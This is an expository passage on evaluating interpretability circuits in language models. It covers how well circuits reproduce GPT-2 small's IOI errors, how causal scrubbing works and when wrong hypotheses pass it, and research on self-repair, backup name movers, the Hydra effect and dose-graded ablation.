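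In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They restricted each task to a list of possible answers and took the one with the highest logit as the model's choice. They then measured how often the circuit made the same choice, separately for prompts the model gets right (correct agreement) and prompts it gets wrong (error agreement).

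The experiments covered IOI in GPT-2 small, docstring completion in the four-layer model, and six combinations of model and task from MIB, covering science questions and subtraction. They used mean, resample and optimal ablation for IOI and docstrings, and activations from paired prompts for the MIB tasks. The IOI test prompts were selected from a draw of 100,000, keeping all 884 that GPT-2 small gets wrong and a sample of 10,000 that it gets right, and the results were weighted to match all 100,000.

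| IOI circuit | Size | $\Phi$ (mean ablation) | Correct / error agreement (mean ablation) | Correct / error agreement (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% |

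Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Optimal ablation gave similar results, with error agreement between 8.1% and 44.0%. IOI has only two possible answers, so random guessing would reproduce half the errors, and most of these circuits reproduced fewer.

The overall error rate would have hidden much of this. By these figures, the hand-found circuit would make roughly 630 errors on the 100,000 prompts, not far below the model's 884, but only about 130 of them would be on prompts the model also gets wrong.

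One explanation is that the model's errors tend to be narrow choices, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by matching each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin (within 0.1 logits). On IOI, the gap remained. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these narrow correct choices and 14.8% of the errors. On several sets of science questions, the gap shrank or vanished. On the harder questions, with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, which was below the 54.9% agreement on errors.

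Some circuits had no gap between correct answers and errors even without matching. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit for docstrings reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. A small gap can also reflect a worse circuit. Resampling narrowed the gap for the hand-found docstring circuit from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because the circuit stopped reproducing many of the model's correct answers.

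The rarity of errors among the search prompts does not fully explain the gap. Gemma 2 2B answered 38.4% of the search prompts incorrectly on the harder science questions, but a circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position. At each step they used gradients to shortlist additions, tested those exactly, and chose the best set after penalties for lost correct answers and for size. They ended with 63 additions.

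On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore agreed with the model on 137 more of its errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3% error agreement. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, far enough to lose as many correct answers, reached only 20.4%. The additions therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

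Part of that information concerns the object. GPT-2 small wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the original circuit leaves out parts that respond to the object, although it doesn't show that romance is a factor.

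The improved circuit is more complex than the original, which had only 26 heads. On a further set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search's intended limit of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues studied the mechanism for only one circuit on one task. They describe reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### Performing the task and explaining the model

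Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals, finding components that help a model do a task and finding every component that affects its behaviour, including those that make the model perform worse. Many studies mix the two, for example by searching for both kinds of component and then rewarding circuits for high performance.

A circuit that scores 1.486 on IOI shows that a few hundred edges are enough to produce the right name when activations elsewhere are set to their averages. But it is seriously flawed as an explanation of GPT-2 small, because it is more confident than the model and gives the right answer on most prompts where the model fails. It therefore does little to explain why the model made a particular mistake.

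Wang and colleagues' test prompts show the difference. The circuit works mainly by discarding the repeated name, so they wrote prompts that repeated the right name too. For example, where John was the giver and "Mary" the right answer, they added "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts.

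*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts. On ordinary IOI prompts, the circuit's logit difference was 0.895 times the model's. When the correct name was repeated too, the model's logit difference dropped to 2.138 while the circuit's stayed high, so the ratio rose far above 1. The circuit therefore behaves differently from the model on these prompts. It also doesn't fit the researchers' description of how it works, because an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to choose.

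## Causal scrubbing as a test of a hypothesis

The faithfulness test for the IOI circuit ablates everything outside the 26 heads but leaves those heads running as usual. The score would therefore be the same even if Wang and colleagues had described every head's role incorrectly. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations generally suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

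Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research in 2022, also tests the description of what each component does. If a component matters only because it carries one feature of the input, replacing its activation with one from any other input that has the same feature should not hurt the model's performance.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

To use the method, a researcher has to write the hypothesis as three parts:

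- $G$, a computational graph of the model. The researcher can redraw it freely, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, if it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset. The graph usually includes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is.
- $I$, an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- $c$, a mapping that matches each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$, and each edge of $I$ to an edge of $G$.

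Any node of $G$ without a match is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The mapping doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature, so causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs with the same value at a node of $I$ have interchangeable activations at the matching node of $G$. It can't distinguish "the number exceeds 3" from "the number is at most 3", because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

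Redwood Research's example is a model that takes three numbers and answers True or False. Components A, B and C feed a later component, D, which determines the answer. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D combines the two checks with OR, so the third number and C are irrelevant.

Suppose we run the model on (5, 6, 7) and take replacement activations from (8, 0, 4). We may replace A's activation, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3, but not B's, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. Replacing B's would still leave the OR true, since A's check is enough, but causal scrubbing allows only swaps that preserve the feature at the node being swapped.

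### The algorithm

The program works backwards from the output and makes as many permitted replacements as it can:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For each relevant parent of the current node, draw a random input that agrees with the current node's input on that parent's feature. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for that parent, using the new input.
3. For the irrelevant parents of the current node, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
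4. Compute the current node from the activations of its parents.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

One run of the example might go like this:

| What the program needs | What the input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Nothing | (5, 6, 7) |
| D's activation | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A's activation | The first number exceeds 3 | (9, 2, 1) |
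| B's activation | The second number does not exceed 3 | (1, 3, 8) |
| C's activation | Nothing | (2, 7, 5) |
| A's second and third numbers | Nothing | (6, 1, 8) |
| B's first and third numbers | Nothing | (4, 6, 2) |

Once the program draws (8, 0, 4) for D, the inputs for A and B have to match that input instead of the reference, so B's check can now be false. The program then runs A on (9, 1, 8), B on (4, 3, 2) and C on (2, 7, 5), and D combines the results. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should do as well on average as it does without the swaps.

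The irrelevant parents of a node share one random input, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. A relevant component that feeds two later components gets a separate input for each, as in the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Redwood Research proved that the algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible while preserving the joint distribution of the features that enter each node of $I$.

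Circuit discovery tests a special case. If a researcher claims only that certain edges matter, and makes no claim about what information they carry, the relevant activations must come from the original input, so the program can resample only the irrelevant edges.

### Results on a parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The score was the share of loss recovered:

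$$1-\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the labels are randomly reassigned to the model's outputs. It was 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact model.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers of "(" and ")". Head 2.1 checks that no part of the string closes more brackets than are open. | 88% |
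| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| Also, heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's count and on the first parenthesis | 88% |
| Instead, head 2.1 relies on a separate check at each position | 84% |
| Both additions | 72% |

The first row's description of heads 1.0 and 2.0 leaves out a check, and only comparing its score of 88% with the score of 93% shows that this check matters. Strings with equal numbers of each bracket and a wrong first bracket are rare in random data, so the two features nearly coincide.

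The later scores fall because more detailed claims permit more swaps. Testing the final hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, and 42 of those inputs feed head 2.1. That head responds to any sign of imbalance, so one unsuitable input can change the answer. The separate check at each position recovered only 77% until the researchers described head 0.0's attention more accurately.

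Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that made the same prediction for every string could score higher. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave each one a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57 and recover 87% on the same scale. The scrubbed model's loss was about 1.22 because it still made confident predictions, and many were wrong. Redwood Research chose shuffled labels as the baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and it warned that the percentage isn't meaningful as a fraction.

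### Results on induction heads

The other test was on a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at a later "urs" the head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts that "ley" comes next.

In the usual account, an induction head's query and value come straight from the token embeddings, and its key comes from a previous token head. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text, with prompts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from other text, and the percentages below give the share of that increase avoided under each hypothesis.

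| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the first-layer heads' average attention to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Return to 2, but treat three heads as attending only to the current token when forming the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

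The usual account looks reasonable for the value and the key, but it explains only about a third of the effect when all its claims are tested together. The second refinement helped because the heads also check whether earlier tokens match, as in the Dursley example, where both "D" and "urs" repeat.

The third refinement recovered the most loss by leaving more of the model unchanged. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so replacing their attention with an average lost information. But all those copies have the same embedding, so attending to any of them gives much the same output as attending to the current token. The fourth refinement uses this fact to make a more detailed claim, but recovers five percentage points less of the loss. The researchers preferred it, though the score alone can't determine how much accuracy to give up for a better explanation.

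These hypotheses specify which paths carry information but assign no human-readable features to the nodes, so scrubbing them tests a fine-grained circuit more than a description of what its parts compute. The percentages also use a different baseline from those for the parenthesis checker, so 86% here doesn't mean a better explanation than 72% there.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

In 2023, researchers outside Redwood tested causal scrubbing on small graphs they had built themselves, so they knew the right answers. One graph added four digits from left to right. They tested all 24 orders of addition as hypotheses. As expected, swapping the first two digits made no difference, and hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong generally had higher losses.

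Another graph checked whether $1/x_0<1/x_1$ for positive numbers. The hypothesis that it checked whether $x_0>x_1$ passed perfectly, because the two conditions always agree. That hypothesis describes the output correctly, but not the steps. Similarly, a single node labelled "sorts the list" fits any sorting algorithm. A hypothesis that assigned the steps of one algorithm to separate nodes could fail if the model used another.

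Claiming that too much information matters also makes a hypothesis more likely to pass. In the three-number example, suppose a researcher claims that A carries the exact first number, when it only carries whether that number exceeds 3. The program can then swap A's activation only between inputs with the same first number, which does no harm. If every component supposedly needs all the information in the input, there are no swaps to make, and the hypothesis always passes.

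A more serious failure occurs when gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. Suppose the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, but the model returns the first bit, and a researcher wrongly claims that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
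| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This model does no better than chance, but cancellation can also happen in a model that has learned most of its task. The researchers built a graph that adds a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that this number doesn't matter. When it is resampled, the error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels.

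Breaking a correlation inside the model can improve the model's score. Suppose two components add errors that are always both 1 or both −1, so the squared error is 4. If we resample them separately, they cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 2. Redwood Research found a similar effect in the parenthesis checker. Splitting head 2.1's input into parts and drawing them from different strings raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%, apparently by diluting signs of imbalance. The researchers did not accept the higher score as evidence for the more detailed hypothesis.

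### Scoring single inputs and the worst swap

One way to prevent cancellation, as with faithfulness scores, is to take the absolute change on each input before averaging. For XOR, the absolute change on each run is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5 instead of 0. For the faulty sum, the average is 1. Either result would show that the hypothesis is false.

Redwood Research compared only average losses because matching every output would also require explaining any noise in the model's behaviour, even noise unrelated to why the model performs well. A per-input score is better for testing explanations of individual answers, but it may be poor even for a good explanation of average performance.

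Another remedy is to look for the permitted swaps that increase the error most. In the XOR example, we can always choose a first bit that makes the answer wrong, which raises the average error from 0.5 to 1. In the faulty sum, always setting the last number to 1 raises the average error from 2 to 3. Redwood Research proposed a related test in which an adversary may add detail to the hypothesis. In the parenthesis checker, the adversary could require all parts of head 2.1's input to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%.

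The worst case is harder to use to measure partial accuracy, because one damaging swap can determine the result. It also doesn't help when a hypothesis permits no swaps, or when two features coincide throughout the dataset.

Causal scrubbing is also limited when a component carries a continuous quantity, because it swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value, and there may be few of these. For the parenthesis checker, the researchers avoided this problem by splitting head 0.0's output into a part predicted from the proportion of open brackets and a remainder, then resampling the remainder. The recovered loss barely changed from 88%, which supports their account of how the head represents the proportion.

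### Comparison with causal abstraction

The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues also match a model with a simpler graph, under a theory called causal abstraction. The main difference from causal scrubbing is that a swap can change a feature, and the test is whether the model's output then changes as the simpler graph predicts.

Suppose the three-number model runs on (1, 6, 7), so only B's check is true. Replacing B's activation with its activation from (8, 0, 4) should make both checks false and change the answer from True to False. An interchange intervention makes this swap to test the prediction, but causal scrubbing never does.

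Interchange interventions also compare the model's output with the interpretation's output on each run. This comparison would rule out the false XOR hypothesis, since the first and second bits differ on half the inputs. Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose swaps, so reversing True and False at D in the interpretation would not change the scrubbing result.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another way. An ordinary interchange intervention gives a component one activation, which all later components receive. Causal scrubbing can give each later component a version computed from a different input, so it can expose a dependence between two paths that interchange interventions leave intact. It can take more computation, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes causal scrubbing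 as making fewer interventions than other methods, which is true of the kinds of swap it allows, although a single run may combine many swaps.

Both approaches need a starting hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers may miss real structure if they test the wrong matches between model and interpretation. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) gives an example of a plausible match that failed, in a transformer that extracts a chosen digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. A natural method is to compute $B^D$, where $D$ is the digit's position, then $N/B^D$, then round down and read off the digit. Probes could decode the intermediate values from the activations, but interventions showed that these values were not the main causal intermediates on the paths the researchers had identified.

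### Use since 2022

Few researchers have used the full method on language models. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, says in comments on Redwood Research's original post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He suggests that others avoided the method because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Lawrence Chan, another developer, replies that it has worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

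Causal scrubbing scores are also hard to interpret. Shlegeris wrote of results such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In the same discussion, an ACDC author said that ACDC helps develop a hypothesis, while causal scrubbing mostly tests one.

Researchers still use causal scrubbing as a standard for strict testing. Gao and colleagues concede that their sparse circuits don't fully meet it. To test whether exact activation strengths mattered, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values, which often worked, but not for every task. Replacing irrelevant nodes with random values from the training distribution also impaired the circuits much more than mean ablation did. They leave full causal scrubbing to future work, arguing that mean ablation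 is more likely to understate a circuit's quality than to overstate it.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) likewise cites causal scrubbing as a stricter standard than activation patching, but develops its own test. It trains transformers on sequences from a random process with known hidden states, then checks whether states extracted from the activations predict how new sequences unfold and have the expected effects when patched.

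## Backup components and self-repair

The three name movers in the IOI circuit copy the right name to the output, yet GPT-2 small does almost as well without them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on prompts from a single template, where the logit difference averaged 2.57. Zeroing the outputs of all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, and zeroing those of the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30.

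| Heads zeroed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of zeroing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A researcher who ablated only the name movers would conclude that they supply about a tenth of the logit difference, and might leave them out of the circuit. Adding up the separate effects of all eleven heads wouldn't correct the mistake, because ablating them together has 1.9 times the effect of that sum. Ablating the backups together has an effect of 0.30 when the name movers are intact and 1.02 when the name movers have already been ablated.

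In self-repair, later components change in ways that offset part of the damage from an ablation. To see where the compensation came from, Gong and colleagues added up each group's direct contribution to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.1 |
| The other 133 | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.2 |

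The backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from a group that includes the negative name movers, which normally push the logits of names down. Later components can therefore offset a loss either by supporting the right answer more or by opposing it less, and the size of the ablation effect doesn't show which has happened.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused GPT-2 small to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

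"The Hydra Effect" measured the importance of each layer on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a person plays. A layer's direct effect was how much its output added to the logit of the model's top prediction. Its total effect was how much that logit fell under resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts from the dataset. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

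In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top prediction, and lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. At that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

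A toy model shows why the two kinds of compensation are easy to confuse. In it, one component passes on a signal of 1, and a later component adds its own output.

| Later component | Output, intact | Output, first component zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the signal | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Replaces the signal if it is missing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Ablating the first component does not change the output in either row. In the first row, the component's signal never reached the output. In the second, it supplied the whole output, but another component replaced its contribution after the ablation.

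### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They took passages from The Pile, a large training dataset, and replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text from the same dataset. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

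where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit directly, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. If the replacement output adds nothing, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Self-repair appeared in many later heads across the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models tested. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

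Part of the effect came from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so replacing it tends to make the stream shorter. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

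$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. This figure is rough because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, and they note that 30% could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The effect of normalisation also depends on the type of ablation. On the top 2% of tokens for one head in Pythia-160M, normalisation amplified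 the remaining stream in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

They traced another part of self-repair to neurons that read the ablated head's output and cancel some of it, so ablating the head also removes the cancellation. In Llama 7B, they ablated head 8 of layer 30 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens.

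A model might have several heads that can do the same job because each layer improves on the current guess. Under this hypothesis, a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even without an ablation. These heads also start copying names on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind, so the hypothesis doesn't cover every component.

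Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They were less worried about its effect on circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will still stand out even when self-repair hides part of their contribution. The main risk is for borderline components, or for narrow tasks where the compensation is nearly complete.

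### Finding backups by ablating twice

Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method, looks for components that become more important after others are gone. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the program measures the effect of ablating $u$ with $S$ in place and again with $S$ ablated. The score is the increase:

$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

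Here $z_M$ is the model's full list of logits when the heads in $M$ are ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so raising every logit equally counts as no change. Each prompt requires two forward passes per head plus one with only $S$ ablated, which is 283 passes for the 141 heads other than the name movers.

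Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. In their construction, components $b$ and $n$ both have an activation of 1. The output is 1 if either the primary set or $b$ is active (an OR gate), and $n$ does not affect it.

| Primary set | Output | Output with $b$ ablated | Output with $n$ ablated |
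|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the primary set is in place, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same ablation effect and a gradient of zero, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. Once the primary set is removed, ablating $b$ changes the output, but ablating $n$ does not.

The proof shows that such a case is possible, but the IOI backups are easier to find. They already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and measurements that the proof does not cover can detect them there. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for several rankings, which measures how well each one separates the eight backups from the other 133 heads.

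| Ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect, name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Increase in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Increase in AtP* score | 0.938 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Comparing the two states clearly helps, whether by exact ablation or gradients. But the last two rows show that a researcher can find these particular heads without ablation if they already know which heads are the name movers or what a name mover attends to. The figure of 0.941 also makes the shortlist seem more precise than it is. Only four of the documented backups were in the top eight heads, and six were in the top twenty.

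The result doesn't depend on zero ablation, since the area was 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resampling. Holding the normalisation factors at their intact values raised the area to 0.983, so normalisation isn't what makes the backups stand out. The choice of primary set matters much more. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, their effect on the output and their depth in the model. Using each of these sets as the primary set gave an average area of 0.40, worse than chance.

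Their tests of what the selected heads do are less conclusive. In one test, they ablated the name movers and held eight other heads at their intact outputs, which stopped those heads from responding to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 when the eight heads were the documented backups, by 0.90 when they were the top eight from conditional co-ablation, and by 1.36 when they were the top eight from AtP*, none of which is a documented backup. A large drop therefore shows that a group of heads takes part in the compensation, but not that it contains the backups.

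They also tested whether removing the selected heads along with the name movers had the same effect as removing the documented backups along with them. The resulting logit differences were off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. Adding the selected heads to a circuit without backups did make it more complete, reducing the gap between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24.

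No other circuit has documented backups to test against. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between a head's score and its measured share of the repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the selected heads together with the main induction heads did, on average, 6.7 times as much damage as ablating random heads with them, but AtP* reached 6.9 using the intact model alone.

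### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already responding in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

Their method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail. Let $a$ be a component's activation on one prompt and $a'$ its activation on the other, with midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

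$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the opposite prompt. The table shows the results for an invented component whose activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
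|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean of the two | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor is a true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Donor is a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Zeroing this component more than reverses its signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Replacing its activation with one from a randomly drawn input either changes nothing or reverses the signal. In both ablations, the size of the change depends on the activations, and the researcher usually doesn't know how large it is.

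Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of doses and measured the contribution of later directions, most of them single neurons. To measure a direction's contribution, they swapped in its value from the opposite prompt, with the core at the same dose in both runs, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they describe the contribution of a direction $r$ as a straight line:

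$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The first term is what the direction contributes independently of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. The paper calls a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive slope a relay.

For neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line is roughly $-0.20-0.65\lambda$. The neuron contributes −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 when the core carries no signal, and 0.46 when the signal is reversed. Comparing only the first two states would suggest 0.65 of self-repair by the neuron. On this account, the neuron was already opposing the core in the intact model, and weakening the core reduced that opposition rather than switching on a backup.

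Of the 81 directions that could respond to the core, Ahmad and colleagues count 68 as following the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A direction counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't show that the response is linear. They tested linearity separately by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicting the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. But curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, so the response is smooth and only approximately linear. Beyond a dose of −1, it usually levels off.

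Ahmad and colleagues examined the split between counterweights and relays only in directions whose weights clearly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, on one task and at one token position, so it doesn't describe these models as a whole. They could partly predict a slope's size from the weights by measuring how closely the vector the core writes matches what the later direction reads (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82). The same measure predicted the direction's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

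They repeated the experiment on IOI, treating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairing each prompt with a version that swapped the two names. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 was by far the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they included 10.7 in the core.

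### Whether anything switches on

The two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest, because a counterweight needn't oppose the right answer overall. In Mistral 7B, the fitted line for neuron 4907 in layer 24 is $0.095-0.093\lambda$, so the neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model ($\lambda=1$) and 0.095 once the core's signal is removed ($\lambda=0$). Gong and colleagues look for this pattern in a dormant backup, but a steady response to the core produces it without any switch.

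Gong and colleagues' measurements also suggest a gradual response. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average effect of ablating a backup at each stage. The effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in nearly equal increments with no sign of a threshold. However, these are averages over heads and prompts, so they could hide sudden changes at different points.

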